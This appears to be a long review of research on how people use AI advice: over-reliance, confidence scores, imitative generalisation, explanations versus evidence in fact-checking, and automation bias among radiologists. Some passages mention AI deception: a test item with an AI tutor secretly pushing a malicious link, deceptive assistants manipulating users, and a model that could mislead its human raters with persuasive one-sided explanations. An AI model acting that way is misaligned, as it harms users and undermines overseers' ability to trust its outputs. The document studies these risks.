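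The researchers then looked at the questions on which the model was least confident, mostly the bottom 10% from each source. New participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. On the 122 test questions, individual accuracy was 28.4% without help and 38.3% with it, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

| | Questions | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with two candidates | Extra right responses |
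|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | 24 |
| Model wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | 12 |
| All | 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | 36 |

Two-thirds of the gain came from the 38% of questions that the model got right. Xu and colleagues conclude that people over-relied on the model, because the improvement was statistically significant only on those questions. As with the flags on crisis calls, finding a significant gain in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the two gains differ. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.09 for that difference. People could also plausibly have improved on questions the model got wrong, because its second candidate could still be right.

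How often people took the advice is more worrying. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Treating these as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of 0.46, close to the 0.43 from Berger and colleagues' ten datasets. If anything, the 0.46 is too high, since it also counts people who would have given the model's answer anyway. The response bias, c, was −0.51 instead of 0.63, which means people were much more willing to accept advice. There is no sign that a second candidate and reasons made them better at judging it.

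Xu and colleagues also examined individual questions and found that the candidates helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for example by giving someone with a long text a specific claim to look for. The candidates did harm on tedious questions, where people seemed to take a suggestion as a shortcut. On 15 questions, the majority answer was right without help but wrong when people saw two wrong candidates, though some of these changes may be due to chance, since different people answered each time. People also tended to fix on the first candidate and discount the second, even when the second was right, so for those who did this, a list of two worked much like a firm recommendation.

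### Splitting a question into parts

Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into subtasks, about nine on average. The model answered each subtask and referred those on which its confidence was below 80% to a person for help. It then combined all the answers into a final one. This reverses the usual roles, since the person advises the model, which makes the decision.

The table shows accuracy on the same 122 questions, using the majority answer of the people.

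| Source of questions | Questions | People alone | Model alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual research | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |
| All | 122 | 35% | 38% | 30% |

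The clearest success was in factual research, where questions often required several separate facts, so people could look up the ones the model had low confidence in. On the long stories, the model referred only 0.5% of subtasks to people, so the final answers were almost entirely the model's. The gain on very hard expert questions came from only two questions.

Every answer on detecting deception was wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussing gardening was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the question into ten subtasks about topics such as weeds and ground cover. None covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people could not correct the error by answering the subtasks well. When a model splits up a case, it decides what matters about it, and an operator who sees only the parts may have no way to notice an error in that decision.

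### Stated confidence

A calibrated percentage lets operators compare the model's chance of being right with their own, without having to find a flaw in the model's reasoning. The earlier model gave 96% confidence to 50 answers, of which 48 were right, and 64% to the other 50, of which 32 were right. If an operator working alone would be right 70% of the time in both groups, they can expect to get 48 + 35 = 83 cases right by accepting the answers given at 96% and using their own judgment on the rest, compared with 80 for the model alone and 70 for the operator alone.

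The strategy depends on operators knowing how accurate they are on the cases the model finds difficult. If those cases are hard for people too, and the operator gets only 56% of them right, the total falls to 76 and accepting everything would be better.

The percentage also has to tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Xu and colleagues tried 19 ways of measuring GPT-5-mini's confidence. On the deception questions, a right answer was barely more likely than a wrong one to have the higher confidence, whichever measure they used. Recalibration can't fix this, because it only changes the numbers attached to each level of confidence.

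Even a good percentage is hard to use, because an operator must weigh it against their own impression of the case, and people tend to stay too close to their first estimate. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, argue that people may therefore decide better with less information. Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant has a 30% chance of repaying, and moves 40% of the way towards the model's estimate. A score of 60% moves the officer to 42%, so they refuse a loan that will probably be repaid. If the model reports only that the score is above 50%, and applicants in that group repay 85% of the time, the officer moves 40% of the way towards 85%, reaching 52%, and approves the loan.

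Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 150 loan specialists, who judged simplified versions of real applications and earned a bonus for each correct decision. Some worked without a model, some saw a model's estimated probability of repayment, and others saw only whether that estimate was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Those with the 50% threshold were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the probability and 6 points more accurate than those without a model. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the probability. When given a choice, over half the participants preferred a yes-or-no signal or no model to the probability.

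This result supports hints less than it may seem to, because the 50% threshold was effectively a firm recommendation. It showed the specialists which outcome the model rated more likely, and anyone who believed it could decide at once. The specialists had no useful information beyond what the model had, so their best policy was to follow it every time. The threshold worked better than a number that left them more to think about.

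Operators who know something the model doesn't may need its exact score. Suppose the loan officer learns that an applicant has just lost their job, which cuts the odds of repayment to a quarter of what they were. A score of 60% would fall to 27%, and the officer should refuse the loan, but a score of 95% would fall only to 83%, and they should approve it. An officer told only that the score was above 50% couldn't tell these two cases apart.

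Coarse categories can also describe how reliable an answer is. The model with two levels of confidence could label its answers "reliable" and "doubtful" without losing any information. For an operator who is right 70% of the time, the useful boundary between the labels is 70%, not 50%, so the best boundary varies between people. Dreyfuss and Hoong use a statistical model to predict that choosing a threshold for each specialist from their past decisions would add 2.5 points of accuracy.

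### General rules

A model could give people a rule to apply themselves to a whole class of cases, instead of advising them on one case at a time. Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, AI safety researchers who worked on the idea at OpenAI, developed a proposal of this kind, known as "learning the prior" or "imitative generalisation". A model can learn from more data than anyone could read, and they wanted a way to use what it has learned on questions where nobody can check its answers. A model trained only on questions that people can check might learn to give answers that look right to people instead of answers that are right.

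In Barnes's example, a model learns to identify dog breeds from labelled photos in which every husky is standing on snow. It must then label new photos, in which some huskies are on grass. The model may have learned that a photo with a lot of white in the lower half shows a husky. This rule fits the labelled photos as well as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", but it fails when a husky is on grass. People find the rule about the dog's appearance far more plausible, even if they have never heard of huskies.

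The proposal uses this judgment to choose between written instructions, called z. The best instructions are those that maximise

log prior(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

prior(z) is how plausible people find the instructions z before seeing the data. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that a person using the instructions assigns to the known label yᵢ for photo xᵢ. The sum runs over all the labelled photos. Instructions score well if they are plausible and lead people to the right labels.

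Suppose people give the rule about wolf-like dogs a prior of one in a thousand and the rule about white pixels one in a million. With either rule, they give each of 20 known labels a probability of 90%. Using natural logarithms:

| Rule | log prior(z) | Sum over 20 photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky looks like a wolf | −6.9 | −2.1 | −9.0 |
| A white lower half means a husky | −13.8 | −2.1 | −15.9 |

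The rule about wolf-like dogs is chosen because people find it more plausible. People then use it to label a sample of the new photos, and a second model learns to label the rest as they would. The step from snow to grass thus relies on human judgment. Since people can't rate every possible set of instructions, other models would learn to predict their ratings and labels during the search.

The prior protects against a bad rule only if the two rules fit the data about equally well. If the snow rule led people to assign each known label a probability of 95% instead of 90%, it would gain 0.054 per photo and overtake the better rule after 128 photos. In a large dataset, a misleading pattern can outweigh people's doubts even if it is only slightly more predictive.

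#### Recognising an exception

A general rule can help a person notice an error they would miss if the model gave only a label. If a model labels a photo "husky", someone who doesn't know the breed has little to check the label against. If the model instead gives the rule that a photo with a white lower half shows a husky, they can see that the rule would misclassify a photo of a poodle in the snow. They can look for such counterexamples in cases they already understand, before they need the rule for a difficult one. A counterexample also gives them reason to doubt the rule's other classifications, whereas one wrong label may look like an isolated mistake.

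Rules differ in how much judgment they leave to the person. Someone who believes that huskies look like wolves must still judge whether the dog in the photo does, so that rule is a hint. The rule about white pixels leaves almost nothing to judge and works more like a firm recommendation for every photo with snow.

This benefit comes from a rule that people can read, and the proposal does not fully use it. People judge in advance whether the instructions are plausible, but when labelling photos they are supposed to assume that the instructions are true. Someone who follows that assumption strictly would label an exception wrongly even if they recognised it. An operator who keeps the final say could instead overrule the rule when they recognise an exception, much as anyone who knew about Professor Glotz's broken leg would ignore his Friday habits.

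#### Objections to the proposal

The most serious objection is that useful knowledge may not fit into rules that people can read. Experts often struggle to put into words much of how they recognise a breed or a tumour. Instructions that captured everything a large network had learned might be as big and complicated as the network itself. Christiano suggested that other AI systems could help by arguing about what the instructions imply and showing people only the relevant parts. People would then depend on those systems to choose the right parts.

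The instructions could instead include a neural network with notes on what each part detects. But the notes might be wrong. If someone labelled a snow detector a "husky detector", that label would fit the training photos as well as the correct one, so people would have to notice from the network's structure that it made no sense.

Critics also doubt that people can judge how plausible a long set of instructions is. People are poor at assigning probabilities even to simple claims, and the claims in a large set affect one another, so nobody can rate them separately and add up the results. Barnes replies that no better source of priors is available than the judgment of people with good assistance, who can choose to use the network's own prior if they trust it more than theirs. This reply makes human judgment the best available standard without showing that it is a good one.

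Finally, searching for good instructions may be much harder than training an ordinary network, so developers would have little reason to do it. The idea is a research proposal, and the husky example illustrates the reasoning but doesn't test whether people given rules make fewer mistakes.

### Rules about when to rely on the model

Mozannar and colleagues (2023) instead used learned rules to teach people when to rely on a model. Unlike the rule about huskies, which describes the dogs, a rule of this kind describes the model. For example, "Ignore the model when there is snow in the photo" helps people anticipate a whole class of likely errors, although it doesn't help them identify a husky.

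Such a rule can improve discrimination even if the operator can't judge individual pieces of advice. In the example of 100 cases, suppose the model does badly on photos taken at night. Of the 14 conflicts in which only the operator is right, 10 involve night photos, compared with 4 of the 24 in which only the model is right. An operator who rejects the model's advice on night photos and otherwise accepts it gains 20 correct answers and loses 4, ending with 86. That gives a d′ of about 1.5.

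Xu and colleagues found errors that suggest some rules to try. In one set of conversations with deceptive assistants, people caught social manipulation that the model missed, such as steering a user towards finding a researcher's email address. The model caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. An operator could rely on the model to spot suspicious links and on their own judgment to spot manipulation.

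A pattern in the model's errors doesn't by itself make a good rule. In the factual research questions, people were right and the model wrong on 12 questions, all of which required only a single fact. But the model may get most single-fact questions right, and then a rule to overrule it on them would lose more correct answers than it saved. To test the rule, researchers would need to count how often each is right when people and the model disagree on new single-fact questions. They would also have to repeat the test when the model changes, because an update could remove the old errors and leave operators rejecting good advice.

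## Evidence and explanations alongside or instead of an answer

A model can give a rule that covers a whole class of cases, or reasons that apply only to the case at hand. It can give these reasons to support its own answer or without giving an answer.

Suppose a fact-checker has to judge the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. One model might answer "accurate" and add that 100 grams of strawberries contain more vitamin C than an adult needs in a day, which is an explanation because it argues for a verdict. Another might give no verdict and show only evidence, such as two quotations, one from a health website that puts an adult's daily need at 40 mg and one from a food database that lists 58.8 mg per 100 grams of strawberries. The fact-checker still has to compare the numbers and decide what counts as a good source. By the test of complete belief, the evidence is therefore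 a hint and the explained verdict is a firm recommendation.

### The argument for explanations

Developers often add explanations in the hope that operators will notice bad reasoning and reject the answer it supports. This works only if four things are true:

1. A wrong answer comes with a worse explanation than a right one.
2. The operator checks the explanation.
3. The operator can see what is wrong with it.
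4. The operator then rejects the answer, without also rejecting many right ones.

Explanations improve discrimination if all four conditions hold. Otherwise, they may still change how much advice people accept, because an answer tends to be more convincing when it comes with a reason.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering the law school questions mentioned earlier. They chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that always following the model would not be the best policy. Each group had about 100 people. Some groups saw only the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or passages for the reviews and short written arguments for the law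 questions.

Explanations did not make people significantly more accurate on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw only the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. Explaining the model's answer tended to raise accuracy when the model was right, but lowered it on the beer reviews and law questions when the model was wrong. People accepted more of the model's advice whether it was right or wrong, which is a shift in response bias.

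One exception was book reviews, where explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people working alone could spot the model's mistakes on these reviews, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the model make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

The law questions did not even meet the condition that wrong answers have worse explanations. The researchers took the argument for each right answer from a test-preparation book, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length. This is arguably fair, because language models can do much the same. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect how the model reached its answer, from plausible ones, which people find coherent. A plausible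 defence of a wrong answer may reveal nothing about where the model went wrong.

### When checking is cheap

Even serious flaws in an explanation won't help an operator notice a wrong answer unless the operator checks the explanation. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people skip this check when it isn't worth the effort, and that most earlier experiments used explanations that took about as much effort to check as doing the task itself.

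For example, suppose a right answer is worth $1 to the operator and the model is right 80% of the time. An operator who accepts every answer unchecked earns 80 cents per case on average. If checking finds and corrects every mistake, an operator who checks earns the full dollar, so checking is worthwhile if the effort costs less than 20 cents. If the effort costs 30 cents, an explanation that cuts it to 10 makes checking worthwhile. So does doubling the reward, which raises the gain from checking to 40 cents.

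In five experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. The 731 participants looked for the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, they over-relied on the AI equally often with and without explanations. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more, and people also over-relied less when right answers paid more. In the last experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to follow.

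Mazes are a favourable case, though, because easy checking helps people who can recognise the flaw, and anyone can see that a route runs through a wall. If a model says that a mole has an irregular border, the operator can check this only by judging the border, which may be what they needed help with.

The argument also has the awkward implication that operators will miss a larger share of the errors when the model is better. If the model is right 95% of the time, checking gains only 5 cents per case, so an operator who sensibly weighs effort against reward will check less.

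### Laypeople and physicians

Experts should be better than laypeople at seeing what is wrong with an explanation. The skin study that Columbia DBMI described, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested both groups. The preprint, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gives the details. In one experiment, 623 laypeople each classified 12 photos as showing a melanoma or a harmless mole. The model was right on 10 of the 12. Everyone saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced its answer, a set of similar images, or a written explanation.

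The table shows how many percentage points each form of help added to people's accuracy.

| Help | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Forms of help that gained more when the model was right also lost more when it was wrong. The written explanation did best overall because the model was right so often. Compared with the bare answer, it gained 4.8 points more when the advice was right and lost 6.5 points more when the advice was wrong. At those rates, it would do better than the bare answer whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time.

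An image classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, then wrote reasons for it. The written explanations therefore could not have exposed a flaw in the classifier's reasoning. They also rarely described features that weren't there. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a standard warning sign. This was true, so a layperson could not have caught the mistake by spotting a false statement in the explanation.

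In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians saw photos of various skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses. This task was much harder, and physicians working alone put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. The model's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whatever the form of help. The physicians were not simply rejecting all advice, since right advice helped them so much.

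But the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, or roughly 380 cases in total. If they would have been right on 11.5% of those cases without help, wrong advice could have turned only about 44 correct answers into wrong ones. These figures also would not count a physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another wrong one from the model.

The researchers also gave the same task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants among them than among the physicians. Participants counted as deferential if they got no case right when the model was wrong, so the label also covers people who ignored the model and made their own mistakes. Physicians know more than students, so we would expect fewer of them to be labeled deferential even if both groups followed the model equally often.

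Explanations didn't make the physicians more accurate than the AI's answer and confidence alone. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with a written explanation and 25.8 without one, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The written explanations did make their confidence match their accuracy more closely. Lead author Orson Xu told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while laypeople use the same explanation to form an opinion. This would also help explain why physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw the explanation before making a diagnosis.

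Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a benefit in another study of doctors, in which radiologists reviewed patient cases with help from a language model that explained its answers in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning led to 7.2% better diagnoses than the model's standard output, which had no explanation, and 9.7% better than a list of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct errors. The gain could also have come from accepting more correct advice, as it did among the laypeople, but radiologists are at least well placed to notice a bad step in an argument about a scan.

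### Two assessments that agree

A model can also support its verdict by showing how it judged different parts of the evidence. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people, who decided whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 judged each car from the photos alone, from the written specifications alone, and from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones.

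The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate assessments based on the photos and the specifications agreed. Participants therefore could not use agreement to judge whether the advice was right. Nobody told them this, so disagreement might have seemed a good reason to be careful.

| Separate assessments | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
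|---|---|---|
| Agree, hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Agree, shown | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Conflict, hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Conflict, shown | 69.4% | 53.3% |

When people were shown that the assessments agreed, they followed more advice, both right and wrong. They did not get better at telling right advice from wrong: d′ went from 0.23 to 0.17, treating the rates of following right and wrong advice as hit and false-alarm rates. Showing people that the assessments conflicted changed almost nothing.

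Outside the experiment, agreement between assessments may well be a sign that a verdict is right, and it is reasonable to treat it as one. The danger is overestimating that sign, since both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake about a car's value twice. Even with all the extra information, including written explanations, participants were right 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by following every verdict.

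### Ten ways to show a fact-check

In all of these experiments, the extra information came with a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the effect of giving people information without a verdict. They took 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written for users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority judgment as correct.

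The team then built an AI fact-checker from a later Gemini model. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. (The strawberry example above is adapted from the researchers' own.) They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 40 runs remained and 24 of them gave the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 60%.

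The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 for which its confidence was 62% or lower. Jain and colleagues used deferral, letting the fact-checker decide the sentences above 62% confidence and having people judge the other 280. They wanted to know whether the fact-checker could still help people judge these harder sentences.

They recruited people online who had no special training in fact-checking and assigned them to ten groups averaging 72 people each. Everyone could search the web. One group got no help from the fact-checker, and eight saw different parts of its output. The remaining group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

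| Help | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row. (A figure caption in the paper gives 69.3% for people without help, but only 67.3% fits the other two figures in that row.)

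Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts helped people more on sentences it got right, but lowered their accuracy by about 19 points on sentences it got wrong.

If agreeing with a right verdict counts as a hit and agreeing with a wrong one as a false alarm, whether or not people saw the verdict, d′ was 0.85 for people without help. It rose to 1.18 when they saw evidence, but only to 0.95 when they also saw the reasoning and verdicts. The verdicts mainly made people agree more, with c moving from −0.14 to −0.60.

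People were misled less when they saw only the fact-checker's overall verdict. They did better when it was right and not significantly worse when it was wrong. People who also saw a confidence score, or the evidence and reasoning, did significantly worse when the verdict was wrong. A verdict alone may still mislead people, since accuracy on wrong verdicts also fell, though not by enough to be significant in a group of this size.

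Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference to accuracy, so the selection seems to have mattered. The fact-checker can make mistakes in searching, selecting quotations or reasoning about them. Someone who sees only the quotations avoids the mistakes in its reasoning and may reach the right answer from the same evidence. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence was often useful even when the verdict was wrong.

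The statistical case for evidence is modest. Its gain over no help has a p-value of 0.023, which would not be significant under a strict correction for comparing nine kinds of help. Evidence was also significantly better than a verdict with a confidence score and the two opposing outputs, but not significantly better than the other six kinds.

The advantage of showing evidence alone also depends on how often the fact-checker is wrong. At the rates in the table, showing evidence, reasoning and verdicts together would produce more right answers than evidence alone if the fact-checker were right more than about 74% of the time. Consistent with this, Jain and colleagues found that some fuller kinds of help did better than evidence alone on sentences where the fact-checker was more confident. Deferral removes most of those sentences and leaves people with the ones where verdicts are most likely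 to mislead them.

### The combined result and the later wave

To see how well the whole arrangement could work, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw evidence and took the majority answer for each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 hard sentences, 24 points more than the fact-checker. Because these sentences make up about 15% of the total, overall accuracy rose less, from 87.7% for the fact-checker alone to 91.3% for the people and the fact-checker together. Overall accuracy was 89.3% when the majority answers came from people who had no help.

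The difference between 89.3% and 91.3% may not be due to evidence. The ratings without help came from the first wave of the study, while those with evidence were collected later, when people who had already taken part could participate again, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, which may have made deferral look slightly better than it would on new sentences.

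Results from a later wave support the suspicion about practice. The raters' unaided score on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the hard sentences, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. When the researchers again combined majority answers with the fact-checker's verdicts, they got 90.3% with no help, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full output.

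The fact-checker's quotations added little for practised raters, perhaps because they had learned to find good evidence themselves, but its verdicts could still mislead them. The best kind of help therefore depends on the user's skill, and developers would have to retest as people improve.

Jain and colleagues also offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus did not reduce the harm from wrong verdicts with reasoning, although the maze experiments suggest it should have reduced over-reliance. Either the bonus was too small to justify more checking, or people couldn't find the mistakes even when they tried. Every kind of help made people slower, and search results alone took the longest.

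### Evidence within reach

Evidence helps only if people read it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report in *Show me the evidence* that only 10–28% of people in earlier experiments clicked the links that came with AI answers. In their own study, they put the evidence on the same screen as the model's verdict, where people could open it with a click. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. This fits the argument that people check more when checking takes little effort.

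Participants judged eight claims and chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of about 1. That is well above most values in this area, but every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence contributed to the result. Choosing to do more research is also easier than committing to the opposite answer.

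A third of the participants saw only the verdict and confidence, while the others also saw one of two kinds of written explanation. The explanations had no significant effect on how often people followed right or wrong verdicts. But 83% of those without an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one. Some people seem to have read the explanation instead of the evidence it summarised, which could lead to mistakes if the summary is wrong.

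Evidence can mislead people too. Warren and colleagues left out the sources of the documents, and participants tried to judge their reliability from the writing. Some treated statistics as a sign of quality. Evidence can also reveal the answer. For the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build, one document included a fact-checker's headline beginning with "No", which was close to a firm recommendation for anyone who believed the headline.

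### Help for people who judge AI outputs

Jain and colleagues chose fact-checking because AI models often produce false or misleading claims and human raters already find these hard to check. Many developers train language models to give the kinds of answers that people score highly or prefer in comparisons, so if raters approve of convincing falsehoods, the model learns to produce more of them. Developers also use human ratings to evaluate finished models, so the same mistakes can make a model look better than it is.

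As models take on harder tasks, raters find it more difficult to tell good answers from bad ones. Another model could help them, but if they simply copy its verdicts, their ratings give the developer nothing it couldn't have got from that model directly. The fact-checker and the chatbot in this study both came from the Gemini family, so they may also miss some of the same errors. A rater who follows the fact-checker too readily would then approve those errors, even though they are the ones that most need a second check.

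The problem would be worse if an AI system tried to mislead its raters. Jain and colleagues cite this possibility as one reason to keep people involved, along with changes in human values and the chance that people will notice things AI systems miss. A deceptive system could write a persuasive explanation for any verdict. Misquoting would be harder if software checked quotations against their sources, as the researchers' software did, but the system could still leave out quotations that count against its verdict.

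Finding out which kinds of help work will also become harder, because experiments like this one need reference answers that are more reliable than both the raters' and the model's. Jain and colleagues expect such answers to be increasingly difficult to collect as models approach or exceed expert ability.

### Evidence for and against each option

A selection of evidence can be one-sided even when every item in it is true. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) describes the usual approach as "recommend and defend", in which the model gives an answer and argues for it. Miller proposes "evaluative AI" instead, in which the model helps people weigh several possible answers by providing evidence for and against each, without choosing one. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this for photos of skin, showing the features that support or count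 against different diagnoses.

The tool uses a statistical measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, it is

weight of evidence = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

Evidence that is more likely if the hypothesis is true has a positive weight, and evidence that is less likely has a negative one. Suppose 60% of melanomas have an irregular border, compared with 15% of harmless moles. The ratio is 4, so an irregular border has a weight of 1.39 in favour of melanoma, using natural logarithms. If an even colour occurs in 20% of melanomas and 60% of harmless moles, the ratio is one third and the weight is −1.10. A mole with both features has a total weight of 0.29, which multiplies the odds of melanoma by 4/3. (Adding the weights assumes that the two features occur independently within each group.)

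An operator who trusts the weights completely could add them up and choose the diagnosis with the best odds. The list is more useful to someone who knows something else about the patient, such as that the mole has grown recently, and can add this to the total. They could also look at the photo and strike out a feature that the model has misread, which they couldn't do if the model gave only a diagnosis.

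In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw evidence for and against a hypothesis made more accurate decisions than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation, and relied less on the model. Under-reliance was slightly higher than with a recommendation. It looks like people got better at telling right advice from wrong and also became slightly more likely to reject advice, since the second change alone would usually lower accuracy if the advice was mostly right.

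Other experiments are less encouraging. In Jain and colleagues' study, the two opposing outputs come closest to Miller's proposal, but they neither helped raters when the fact-checker was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. Raters who saw both outputs scored 64.9%, not significantly below the 67.3% of those without help. Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained the fact-checker to argue both sides, and that these raters had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it. Each output also argued for a verdict, whereas Miller wants the evidence presented without a recommendation.

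Bansal and colleagues tried explaining both possible answers only when the model was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but they didn't become significantly more accurate. An operator who doubts the model's answer still has to solve the case, which may be hard for people too. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they offered two candidate answers with reasons.

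Weighing evidence for several options also takes more work than accepting or rejecting one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer simple recommendations, and that the extra effort makes most sense when the stakes are high and there is time to think. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better when an organisation has to make a large number of decisions.

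### Advice as questions

A model can also turn its reasons into questions. Suppose someone reads an argument that hiring more police must have reduced crime in a city because crime fell afterward. A model could explain that one event following another doesn't prove that the first caused the second. Or it could ask, "If crime fell after the city hired more police, does it follow that the police caused it?" The question points to the same weakness but leaves the reader to decide whether the argument fails.

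*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023) compared questions with explanations in a study of 204 people, who judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Those who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than those who got explanations or no help. The questions were about the reasoning itself, so answering them was part of checking it. By contrast, the assistant that asked people about their preferences before recommending a product made them check its answers less.

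However, the AI system in the experiment was always right, so people could have done very well by simply accepting its explanations. The result therefore suggests that questions made people think harder, but not that questions protect them from bad advice. A question based on a mistaken analysis could make an operator doubt a sound argument. Testing for that would require a system that sometimes asks about flaws that aren't there.

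## What people do when the advice is wrong

An operator who receives wrong advice can override it and decide the case correctly. Over time, they can also learn from the outcomes of past cases that the model makes mistakes, and adjust how much they rely on it. Robustness to counterexamples (cases where the model's advice is wrong) is the ability to do both.

Some people can reject wrong advice without losing trust in the model, or lose trust in it after accepting wrong advice. A radiologist may reject a wrong diagnosis because the scan plainly contradicts it, yet trust the next diagnosis as much as ever. Another may accept ten wrong diagnoses, read the biopsy reports, and then stop using the model even for cases it handles well. People need evidence about the case before they decide if they are to reject wrong advice, but the evidence they need to learn how far to trust the model may arrive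 months later or not at all.

When people fail to override wrong advice, researchers often attribute the failure to automation bias. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

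### Radiologists and wrong categories

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast images that helps determine the next steps in a patient's care. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that the researchers had chosen but presented as coming from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

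| Radiologists | Number | Chose the right category after right advice | Chose the right category after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI suggested the wrong category. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was higher than the true category.

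The radiologists had advice on every mammogram, so these figures don't show how they would have done without it. If they would have got 60% right alone, for example, part of each gap would be the benefit of right advice and the rest the harm of wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated and its error rate was high.

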